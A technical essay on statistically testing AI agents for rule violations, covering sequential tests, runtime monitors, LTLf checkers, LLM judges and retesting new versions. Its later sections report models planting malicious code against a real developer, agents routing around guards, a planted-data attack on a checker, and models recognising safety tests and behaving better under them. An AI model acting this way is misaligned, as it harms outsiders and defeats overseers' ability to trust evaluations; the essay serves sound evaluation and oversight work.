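As a compromise, the tester can start the runs in batches of 50 and check the likelihood ratio after each batch. This adds roughly 25 runs to the average, so testing a good agent would take about 360 runs, or about an hour on 50 machines. With limits of 20 and 1/20, both error guarantees still hold, because Ville's inequality covers checks after every run, including every fiftieth. The tester should wait for the whole batch to finish before checking, since quick runs may break the rule more or less often than slow ones.

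### Stopping inside a single run

A tester can also save resources by halting a run that is going badly. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sequential test that treats each step of a run as new evidence. After every action, a verifier (a second model that judges the agent's work) scores the trace so far. The method tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and halts the run when the scores are strong enough evidence against that hypothesis.

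The measure of evidence after step t is the ratio

M(t) = P(scores so far | the run fails) / P(scores so far | the run succeeds).

If the two distributions were known exactly, the ratio M would be an e-process, and halting a run when M reaches 20 would stop at most 5% of successful runs. On failing runs, the logarithm of M would also grow faster on average than that of any other e-process.

Nobody knows the two distributions, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from earlier runs with known outcomes. For each step they fit a logistic regression g that predicts, from the scores so far, the chance that the run will succeed. By Bayes' theorem,

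M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π),

where π is the overall share of runs that succeed.

An estimated ratio is no longer guaranteed to be fair, so a limit of 20 may halt too many successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues instead choose the limit from a separate set of successful runs. They record the highest value that M reaches in each run and set the limit near the top of these values. They use a binomial calculation to choose the exact position, so that with a probability of at least 1 − δ the limit will halt no more than a share α of future successful runs. This requires at least n successful runs, where n is the smallest number for which (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, n is 29, and with exactly 29 runs the limit is the highest value recorded.

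All this is needed even with an accurate verifier. Suppose 99% of runs get a score of 0.5%, the other 1% get a score of 50%, and both scores are exactly right about the chance of success. Each low-scoring run is unlikely to succeed, but there are so many of them that they produce about half of all successes. A tester who halts every run with a score below 1% therefore loses about half of the successes.

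### Six datasets and three agents

The experiments used three sets of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions. They tested two agents that call tools, Aviary and OctoTools, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. All the results concern whether the final answer was correct. On all six datasets, the test by Sadhuka and colleagues kept the share of successful runs that it halted within the chosen limit. A version that relied on a form of Ville's inequality exceeded its limit on four of them, which shows that errors in the estimated ratio matter in practice.

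On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, the results with a limit of 40% were:

| Method | Successful runs halted | Failing runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, halt below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, limit from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, limit set from data | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator halts far more failing runs than the other method that respects the limit. But it also halts nearly a third of the successful ones, which few users would accept. The verifiers were weak to begin with. They scored a successful run above a failing one between 59% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

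On the MATH dataset, the method did only slightly better than skipping problems at random. The agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49% while it used 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would also use about 84% of the tokens and give about 48% accuracy. The simpler methods did worse than random skipping, because they needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. In the paper's best case, the agent kept 90% of its original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

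### A false-alarm guarantee is not a violation rate

E-valuator's guarantee limits how many good runs it halts, but not how many bad runs continue. In the HotpotQA example, 22% of the failing runs continued. "Bad" here means a wrong answer, so a verifier trained to predict success would have no basis for flagging the coding agent if it fixed a bug correctly but deployed before the tests had passed.

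Sadhuka and colleagues leave detecting unsafe runs to future work, but they note that a user can swap the two hypotheses to control missed detections instead. The company would then set the limit using runs that broke the rule. To be 95% confident of missing no more than 10% of violations, it would need at least 29 such runs, in addition to those used to estimate the ratio. An agent that breaks the rule in 2% of runs produces 29 violations in about 1,450 runs, and one that breaks it in 0.5% needs about 5,800. Both are well above the 523 runs of the fixed plan. A monitor based on a Markov chain learned from past traces also needs data on what leads to a violation.

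The monitor has to check each action before the harness carries it out, because halting a run after the agent has deployed doesn't undo the deployment. If the monitor stopped 78% of violations in time, an agent with a violation rate of 2% would end up at 0.44%, which the company would accept. But the company would need evidence for that 78% on its own rule and tasks. It is simpler to switch the monitor on, treat it as part of the harness, and test the violation rate of the agent and monitor together over whole runs.

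## Turning a run into a correct verdict on a temporal rule

Every stopping rule described so far works on a list of zeros and ones and assumes that every entry is correct. To produce that list, the tester has to state the temporal rule exactly, translate the agent's actions into the rule's terms, and check whether they satisfy it. More runs don't correct a mistake in any of these steps.

### The rule as a formula

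The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). Its formulas combine facts about single steps, such as "deploy" or "pass", with operators for time:

- G φ means that φ holds at every step from here to the end of the trace.
- F φ means that φ holds at this step or a later one.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before that.

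An older version of the logic assumes that traces never end. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use finite traces because they monitor business processes, which end, as agent runs do.

For the coding agent's rule, "no deployment until the tests have passed", the obvious formula is ¬deploy U pass, where ¬ means "not". But U requires the tests to pass at some point, so an agent that never gets them to pass would break the formula even if it never deployed. The company needs the weaker operator W, which drops that requirement:

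¬deploy W pass = (¬deploy U pass) or (G ¬deploy).

A program can check this one event at a time. If the event is a pass, the formula is true whatever happens later. If it is a deployment, the formula is false. After any other event, the same formula applies to the rest of the trace. This gives an automaton with three states:

| State | After "pass" | After "deploy" | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
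| Waiting (the start) | Cleared | Violated | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here it is on two short traces:

| Step | First trace | State | Second trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | Waiting | edit | Waiting |
| 2 | test (fail) | Waiting | test (fail) | Waiting |
| 3 | edit | Waiting | deploy | Violated |
| 4 | test (pass) | Cleared | | |
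| 5 | deploy | Cleared | | |

The second trace is a bad prefix, meaning that every continuation of it violates the rule. The checker can therefore record a violation at step 3 without waiting for the run to end. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) points out that monitoring can stop as soon as a verdict is stable, which also applies to a pass at step 4.

In "Waiting", the agent has followed the rule so far but could still break it. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) calls this current satisfaction, and calls "Cleared" permanent satisfaction. A program tells them apart by checking which states the automaton can still reach. A current violation is one that a later event can repair. For example, if every deployment must be followed by a health check, the trace violates the rule between the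 two events, but the violation is final only if the run ends before the check. A deadline, such as "within five steps", turns that rule into a safety property, because a missed deadline is a bad prefix.

A formula can be clear and still differ from what the company wants. The trace "test (pass), edit, deploy" satisfies the formula above, even though the agent deployed untested code. If the company wants to forbid this, an edit has to move the automaton from "Cleared" back to "Waiting". An agent that never deploys anything also satisfies the formula. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) reports a similar problem with a rule that every name in an answer must appear in some tool's output. A stricter prompt raised compliance, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals to answer, which satisfy the rule because they contain no names.

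### Step limits

Suppose a run reaches its step limit while the automaton is still in "Waiting". The trace contains no violation, but the next step might have violated the rule. How much this matters depends on how long the agent would have continued without the limit.

For example, suppose the test server is down, so the tests can't pass, and at each step the agent has a 0.01% chance of deploying anyway. The chance of a violation is 0.5% within 50 steps and 2.0% within 200. These are the company's acceptable and unacceptable rates, and here they differ only because of the step limit. Without a limit, the agent would eventually deploy with probability 1.

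The step limit is therefore part of the claim. The company can test whether fewer than 2% of runs deploy too early within 50 steps, counting a run that reaches step 50 in "Waiting" as clean. If users will let the agent run for 200 steps, the test runs need the same limit. The company should also report how many runs ended in "Waiting", since only those could have broken the rule later.

A claim that the agent will *never* deploy too early, however long it runs, needs an assumption about what happens after the last recorded step. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent's next state depends only on its present one. The system reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. In the paper's household example, these are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard then counts how often one combination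 of facts follows another in recorded runs. The result is a Markov chain, from which a model checker can compute the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

The coding agent's chain is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that at each step in "Waiting" the tests pass with probability 2% and the agent deploys early with probability 0.01%. The probability u of ever breaking the rule satisfies

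u = 0.0001 + 0.9799u, so u = 0.0001 / 0.0201 ≈ 0.5%.

This result has no step limit, but it depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose the tests can never pass on 5% of the tasks, and the chosen facts don't distinguish those tasks from the rest. A chain learned from many runs of up to 50 steps would give u as about 0.54%. The true value is about 5.5%, because the agent always eventually deploys on the impossible tasks if nothing stops it.

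ProbGuard guarantees that its computed probability is within ε of the true one, with a chance of error of at most δ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of facts. With ε at ten percentage points and δ at 5%, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household tasks, but the experiments used 30 per task. Even with enough traces, a margin of ten points would be too wide to distinguish 0.5% from 2%.

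ProbGuard seems more useful as an alarm. When it warned a household agent of predicted danger, unsafe runs fell from 41% to 14%, while completed tasks fell from 59% to 48%.

### From tool calls to symbols

The automaton reads symbols such as "pass" and "deploy", but an agent's log contains tool calls, arguments and outputs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that records all of these, along with the state of the tools, such as which customer owns an order. One of its rules for a shop's customer-service agent is that before the agent looks up an order, it must have successfully identified the user, and the order must exist and belong to that user. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. Before each call, a solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rule with the call added.

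A rule in this form also solves the problem of code edits after a passed test. The company can require an earlier test run that passed on the same code version the agent is about to deploy.

Agent-C blocks calls that break a rule and has the model generate another. On shop and airline tasks, this raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% refers to the rules as written. If the company uses the same formula to block calls and score runs, it will always count zero violations, even if the agent deploys through a script that the formula doesn't mention. The company needs separate evidence for scoring, such as the deployment server's log.

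Dantas and colleagues review evidence that such gaps matter. In one experiment, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. On another benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain, and the translation result may not carry over to a one-line rule, which is much shorter than a planning problem. Still, a person should read the formula and try it on traces whose verdict is obvious.

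The logs may also lack the events a rule needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded runs against rules such as "no irreversible action without an earlier approval". In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material an agent reads, the rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks but also 29% of the harmless runs. These false alarms occurred because AgentDojo gives the user no turn in which to approve anything, so every risky action looked like a violation.

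Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes such as "payment" or "deletion" by matching keywords in the tools' names. On 54 tool names that they had also labelled by hand, 90% of the classes the method assigned were right, and it found 84% of the classes it should have. One early error came from the keyword "ack", which was meant to catch acknowledgements but also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

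A log can also contain text from an untrusted source. One rule allowed payments only to recipients already in the account data. Kekatos and colleagues got 94% of the flagged payments past this check by planting a single line that looked like account data. The attack stopped working once the checker accepted only answers to lookups the agent had made. For the coding agent, the checker should likewise take "pass" from the test program's exit code, since the agent itself can print "all tests passed".

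### Rule-based checks and language-model judges

Some rules can't be checked from tool calls alone. Whether an agent misled a customer, for example, depends on what its words mean, so testers often ask a second language model to judge the trace. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) sensibly uses fixed checks for anything the log shows directly and a judge for the rest.

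In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can also find the safety violations that rule-based checks find. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcripts of more than 2,000 runs and the source code of the checks. It missed 12 of the 27 violations that the checks had found. With the server logs added, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Since the judge had the information it needed, the checks' advantage came from executing the rule. However, the comparison favours the checks, because violations they couldn't detect didn't count against them.

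Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tests agents with long-term memory, an older Claude model used as the judge missed 2 of 177 unsafe responses but flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports no misses among 36 violations and a false-alarm rate of about 9.5%. But the expert who checked the verdicts read only 50 of the runs that the judge had cleared. Finding no violations in those 50 is compatible with violations in up to 6% of all cleared runs.

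Many papers report only how often the judge agrees with people. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human safety label on 269 of 300 conversations in *DailySafe* (2026), and the automated verdict in *LPS-Bench* (2026) differed from the human one on 8 of 210 runs. The company can't learn from such figures how often the judge misses a violation. If 2% of runs break the rule, a judge that calls every run clean misses every violation but still agrees with the truth 98% of the time.

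People also disagree about whether a run is safe. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators gave the same safety label to only 128 of 160 runs, and the judge matched their label on 85% of those 128. When informed readers disagree about a fifth of the runs, a violation rate of 0.5% has no clear meaning until someone makes the rule more precise.

The order of tests and deployments is recorded, so the company should use a rule-based check. The errors of such a check are mostly systematic. For instance, it might miss every deployment made through a certain script, but the company can fix this once it finds one case.

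### What scoring errors do to the test

Let m be the miss rate, the chance that the checker passes a run with a violation, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags a clean run. A flagged run is either a violation that the checker caught or a clean run that it flagged by mistake, so the observed rate is

r = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f.

With a miss rate of m = 10% and a false-alarm rate of f = 1%, an agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% has an observed rate of 0.45% + 0.995% ≈ 1.4%, so more than two thirds of its apparent violations are false alarms. An agent with a true rate of 2% has an observed rate of 1.8% + 0.98% ≈ 2.8%.

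An SPRT that still compares 0.5% with 2% now tends to fail the good agent, because 1.4% is above 1.08%, the rate at which its log ratio stays level on average. By Wald's approximation, the SPRT fails the good agent about 78% of the time. The fixed plan of 523 runs fails that agent 77% of the time, and it fails even an agent that *never* breaks the rule 42% of the time.

If the tester knows m and f, the remedy is to compare the two observed rates, 1.445% and 2.78%, instead of the true ones. A flagged run then adds 0.654 to the log ratio instead of 1.386, since it might be a false alarm. Both error limits hold again, but the test takes longer. The last column gives Wald's formula for an agent with a true rate of 0.5%:

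| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Observed rates to compare | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50% and 2.00% | 324 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.45% and 1.80% | 360 |
| 0% | 1% | 1.50% and 2.98% | 570 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.45% and 2.78% | 665 |
| 0% | 9.5% | 9.95% and 11.31% | about 2,800 |

When violations are rare, a false-alarm rate of 1% adds far more runs than a miss rate of 10%, because nearly every run is clean and could trigger a false alarm. The last row has the false-alarm rate from *ScopeBench*.

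### When the error rates are uncertain

In practice the tester has to estimate m and f from runs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

v = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose the judge flags 8 of 400 runs. With m = 10% and f = 1%, the corrected rate is 1.1%. It would be 1.7% if f were 0.5%, and 0.6% if f were 1.5%. An uncertainty of half a percentage point either way in f therefore produces a range of corrected rates that spans most of the gap between the company's two rates.

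Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test with a fixed number of runs. If θ is the unacceptable rate, the corresponding observed rate is θ′ = f + (1 − m − f)θ. The agent passes only if its observed rate is below

θ′ − 1.645 √( θ′(1 − θ′)/n + θ²m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

for a 5% limit on false passes. Here n is the number of runs that the judge scored, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hand-labelled runs with and without a violation. The first term under the root shrinks as the judge scores more runs, but the other two don't.

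For the coding agent, the term with f is by far the larger of those two. Even with unlimited judged runs, a good agent passes 95% of the time only if people label roughly 600 clean runs and 50 violations. They could instead test the agent without a judge by reading 523 runs. Calibrating a judge for such a low rate therefore saves labour only if the company can reuse the result for many agents or versions.

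Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the formula relies on a normal approximation. If the judge catches all of ten known violations, the term for m vanishes, even though ten examples can't prove that the judge never misses. It is safer to use exact confidence limits for m and f, and test against the lowest observed rate that a bad agent could have within those limits. The chance of a false pass is then at most the test's error probability plus the chance that the limits are wrong. The same substitution works for the SPRT and for the betting tests that remain valid at any stopping time.

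This can take a lot of labelling. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 1,000 clean runs and misses 10 of 100 violations. If each limit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a bad agent's observed rate could be as low as 2.0% and a good agent's as high as 2.5%. The two ranges overlap, so the company could not guarantee both error rates however many more runs it did.

Having a person read every run that the judge flags takes much less work. If that person rejects all the false alarms, f is zero and only the misses remain. If the judge has caught 36 out of 36 known violations, m is at most 12% with 99% confidence, so at least 1.76% of a bad agent's runs end in a confirmed violation. An SPRT of 0.5% against 1.76%, with an allowed error of 4% for the test and 1% for the limit on m, takes about 450 runs on average for a good agent. With a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, someone has to read about 45 of them.

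The 36 known violations have to resemble the ones this agent would commit. The correction works even if violations are more common among the labelled runs than in the test, but m has to be the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its diagnostics wouldn't detect such a mismatch. If the company made its examples by deleting the test step from ordinary traces, it would learn little from them about how often the judge misses a deployment hidden in a shell script. Checking a random sample of the runs that the judge cleared can reveal some of these misses, but the sample has to be large because most of those runs are clean.

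## Whether the tested runs represent the agent in use

Even when every verdict is right, a pass applies only to runs like the ones tested. The company with the coding agent wants to know about the runs its users will start next month, on tasks nobody has written yet and perhaps with a newer model. No stopping rule can by itself ensure that the tested runs represent those later ones, but some tests require fewer assumptions about the runs than others.

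### Independent runs with one rate

The binomial sums behind the fixed plan and the usual error calculations for the SPRT assume that verdicts are independent and that the violation rate is constant. If the tester draws a task at random for every run, each run has the same chance v of a violation before the task is known, even if the tasks differ in difficulty.

Test runs are not independent when the same condition affects many of them. Suppose the test server is down one day in ten. On those days the agent deploys too early in 20% of runs, and on other days it never does, so the overall rate is 2%. If the tester does all 523 runs on a single day, this agent passes about 90% of the time, although the plan was meant to limit false passes to 5%. Spreading the runs over many days reduces the problem.

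The bet against a 2% rate requires weaker assumptions. As explained earlier, the rate may change from run to run and depend on what happened in earlier runs, as long as it never drops below 2%. The agent may therefore carry memories from one run to the next. The same holds for the SPRT with limits of 20 and 1/20, because it consists of two such bets.

The weaker assumption supports only a weaker conclusion. When the wealth reaches 20, the company can reject the claim that every run's rate was at least 2%, but it can't conclude that the average rate is below 2%. If an agent's rate is 0% for 198 runs and 5% from then on, that claim is false, but the long-run average is close to 5%. In the server example, a hundred clean runs make it almost certain that the server is up, so the bet's result is correct for the rest of that day, when the rate is near zero, but it doesn't establish the rate for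 the month.

The fixed plan tests the average rate over its 523 runs. Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, if the runs are independent, unequal rates make a very low count less likely than equal rates with the same average. An agent whose rates average 2% over them therefore passes no more often than one with a steady 2%. The stitched confidence sequence also covers the average rate of the runs so far, even if the rate drifts, but it is wide. If the observed rate stayed at 0.5%, its upper limit wouldn't fall to 2% until about run 19,900.

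### Easy tasks first

Early stopping makes the order of the tasks matter. Suppose the company has a list of 396 tasks. The agent never breaks the rule on the first half, which is easy, and breaks it 5% of the time on the second half, which is hard. Its overall rate is 2.5%, so it should fail. If the tester works through the list in order, the wealth reaches 20 after 198 clean runs, and the agent passes before it has tried a hard task. This happens every time, so the test's error probability does not describe it. A fixed plan of 523 runs, split evenly between the two kinds of task, fails this agent more than 99% of the time in any order, because it always includes the hard tasks.

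A tester can fall into this without sorting anything, by checking a parallel batch before its slower runs have finished.

The simplest remedy is to draw each task at random from the whole list, allowing repeats. Every run then has a rate of 2.5%, and the agent passes about 1.3% of the time.

Another remedy is stratified sampling, in which the tester fixes the share of each kind of task. Here each round would contain one easy and one hard task, and the tester would check the wealth only after complete rounds. If the two rates are v₁ and v₂ and the runs in a round are independent, the expected multiplier for the round is

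(1.0153 − 0.7653v₁)(1.0153 − 0.7653v₂).

The product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so this product is at most (1.0153 − 0.7653v̄)², where v̄ is the average of the two rates. This bound is at most 1 when v̄ is 2% or more, so the limit on false passes now applies to the average. The argument works for rounds of any size. If 80% of requests are routine and 20% urgent, a round can have four routine tasks and one urgent one. Stratifying also ensures that the test includes the less common kinds of task, which a short random sample may miss.

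### A fixed list or fresh tasks

Random order makes the test valid for the list. Whether the list resembles the work that users will bring is a separate matter. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish estimating an agent's average on a fixed set of tasks from estimating its average over the population the tasks came from. Suppose there are M tasks with N runs each, and let ρ be the agent's rate on a single task. As an estimate of the population average, the observed average has variance

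( τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N ) / M,

where τ² is the variance of ρ from task to task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the observed success rate was 48%. The standard error was 2.0 percentage points for the average on those 20 tasks and 7.3 points for the population average. A tester who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have reported 2.5.

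The difference can be worse for a rare violation. Suppose the coding agent breaks the rule 40% of the time on 5% of tasks, perhaps those with a broken test suite, and never on the rest. Its overall rate is 2%. A random list of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones, in which case the agent passes no matter how many runs the tester does. Even unlimited runs on 20 random tasks would estimate the population rate no more precisely than about 52 runs, each on a fresh task. With one run per fresh task, the variance is v(1 − v)/M, the ordinary binomial value, so the 523-run plan works as designed if the company can find 523 different tasks.

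A fixed list of tasks is still a sensible way to compare two versions of an agent. But a claim about how the agent behaves in use requires a random sample of the tasks it is expected to do, and test suites rarely provide one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a suite of 297 scenarios in which models work as research agents inside AI companies. It advised caution in interpreting the results, partly because the scenarios cover few kinds of misbehaviour. If 297 tasks drawn at random from use produced no violations, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate in use is below about 1%. It couldn't conclude this from scenarios that researchers wrote. Milletarì and Kundu point out that running more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

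### Inputs that somebody chooses

Random sampling from expected use assumes that the choices made in that use have probabilities. Researchers in model checking call a choice without a probability nondeterministic. Reijsbergen and colleagues allow such choices in statistical model checking only if the tester has a definite rule for resolving them, because without one there is no single probability to estimate.

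How often an agent breaks a rule can depend on what its users say. Suppose a coding agent breaks a rule in 0.5% of ordinary runs, but in 30% of runs where the user insists that the tests are broken and the fix can't wait. If users insist in 1% of runs, the overall rate is 0.8%. If they insist in 10%, it is 3.5%. The company can estimate this share from its logs, but the share may change once users learn that insisting works. An attacker will use whatever input succeeds most often, however rare it is among ordinary users.

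A company worried about attackers needs a worst-case claim, that the rate is below 2% for every input an attacker could choose. This is feasible for a short list of strategies. Suppose there are 20 ways of pressing the agent to deploy, and the agent must pass a separate SPRT for each. An agent with a rate of 2% or more under any strategy must pass that strategy's test to pass overall, so the chance of a false pass stays at 5% without a correction for multiple tests. The chances of a false fail add up across the 20 tests, so the limit for each has to drop to 0.25%. By Wald's formula, a good agent then needs about 363 runs per strategy, or about 7,300 in total, which cost about $13,500 at $1.86 each.

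Real attackers also adapt to the agent's replies. Ten possible messages at each of five turns make 100,000 fixed scripts, not counting strategies that depend on what the agent does. Sampling can't cover all of these, so a worst-case claim needs a proof, such as one for the deploy-blocking program mentioned earlier, together with evidence that the agent has no other way to deploy.

The company can also hire people to attack the agent. The bet remains valid even if they learn from each run, because it allows the rate to depend on earlier runs. But if the agent passes, the company learns only that at some point those attackers had less than a 2% chance of succeeding on their next attempt.

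### A new version every few weeks

A pass covers only the version of the agent that the company tested, and results from UK AISI show how much the next version can differ. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of a real developer uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

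So the company should test every new version, but the chance of passing at least one bad version grows with the number of tests. If 20 successive versions are all bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, solve this with an error budget that covers all versions together. They study control policies that learn in a simulator and then replace a policy already in service. Test number k, counting from 0, releases the share

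α / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

of a total budget α. The shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of the budget, and their sum never exceeds α however many tests there are.

When a policy passes, its test's share of the allowed error probability goes to the next test. This is valid because the guarantee limits the chance that *any* unsafe policy is ever deployed. If the policy that passed was safe, its share went unused. If it was unsafe, an unsafe policy has already been deployed, and deploying another doesn't count as a second failure.

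For the coding agent, a 5% budget gives the first version a share of 2.5%, and a good agent then needs about 451 runs on average to pass the bet, instead of the 366 it would need with the full 5%. The tenth version gets only 0.045% and needs about 941 runs if the first nine all fail, but it gets 4.5% and needs about 378 if they all pass. The number of runs grows slowly as the share shrinks because it depends only on the share's logarithm.

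Their full method, Dejavu, also avoids running the new policy before it has passed. It takes recorded runs of the current policy and weights the cost at each step by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the current one to take the same actions up to that point. The weighted average estimates the new policy's cost, and the new policy replaces the current one once an anytime-valid upper bound on that cost is below a limit. If a policy fails, the same recorded runs can be used to test the next candidate, so Dejavu fixes the error levels for a series of candidates before collecting any runs and holds part of each candidate's error level in reserve.

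The experiments used three simulated benchmarks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that steers around hazards, and a small grid of ice. The environment that represented real use was also a simulation, and the researchers deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. They allowed a 2.5% chance of error for the first policy and 7.5% for the sequence of tests, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy should be at most 10%. Over 20 repetitions of each benchmark, Dejavu stayed within that limit and earned more reward than the other two methods that stayed safe. An older method that tested each policy separately hardly improved on its starting policy. A method that learned directly in the environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

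Twenty repetitions are a coarse check of a 10% limit, because a method that failed in 20% of its lifetimes would still have two failures or fewer about 21% of the time. The proof also assumes that the weights never exceed a cap, and they did. The average share of the weight left after capping was 80% for the running robot, 92% for the steering robot and 98% for the ice grid. Capping makes the estimated cost of a new policy too low. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step, the estimate for the running robot could be up to about 20 units too low, against a cost limit of 5. The good results therefore support the method in practice more than they confirm the theorem.

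The weighting is unlikely to work for a language model, whose runs consist of thousands of tokens. The weight is the product of one ratio per token, so even a small change to the model would make the weight vary enormously. The error budget is easier to apply to language models, because it works with any anytime-valid test.

### Models that recognise a test

Retesting helps only if the agent acts the same way in tests as in use. A language model may detect signs of a test, such as invented names or servers that respond oddly, and act differently. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees this more often in its newer models.

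Suppose the coding agent breaks the rule in 2% of runs in use, but recognises three quarters of its tests as tests and never breaks the rule in those. Its rate under test is then 0.5%, and the SPRT passes it 97% of the time. More test runs would only make the company more confident in the 0.5% figure, even though the rate in use is 2%.

The fall from 60% to 0.3% presents this difficulty. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the fall.

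If an agent recognises tests, that hides a share of its violations, as a checker's misses do. The company could correct for this in its calculation in the same way if it knew the share, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs while working, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified one 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, and a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

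Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them when it would leave real people alone. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence. Mythos 5 called the real developer simulated while attacking him. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Counting only violations by a model that believes the situation is real would have excluded all of these incidents.

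A model's answers about what it would do can differ from what it does, so they can't replace test runs. In replays of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would do harm, but it kept attacking in every run they observed.

### Making tests realistic and sampling real use

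One reply is to make the tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably tell from records of real use. This is strong evidence for those models, but a more capable one may find differences that they missed. UK AISI also notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, and a realistic test without such an opportunity would not reveal this. This is of some concern for Mythos 5, because when it stopped short of an attack, the reason it wrote down was mostly a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. It could therefore attack more often where there are fewer obstacles.

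A more direct approach is to check a random sample of the agent's real runs, so that the tasks come from actual use and the agent has no test to recognise. But violations may do real damage before anyone counts them. To reduce this risk, the company could have a person confirm every deployment at first, and count each attempt to deploy too early as a violation. The agent might still act differently once the confirmations end.

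*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) makes such sampling continuous. Its example is a hospital that updates its question-answering model every week and has promised that at most 5% of released answers will fail a rule-based check. The system gives each answer a confidence score and keeps a separate bet for each of 15 cut-offs. It releases only answers that meet the most permissive cut-off whose bet has won enough. The check also covers answers the system holds back, so evidence builds up before the first release. In 480 simulated streams of questions and several other experiments, the paper's method was the only one of ten that kept its guarantee and still released answers in every setting.

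A winning bet refutes the claim that a cut-off was unsafe in every round so far, but the cut-off could still be unsafe in the next round. Khosravi and Huo address this by assuming a limit on how far the risk can drift within a period and by discarding old certificates when a new period begins. If the model changes faster than they assume, the guarantee no longer holds.

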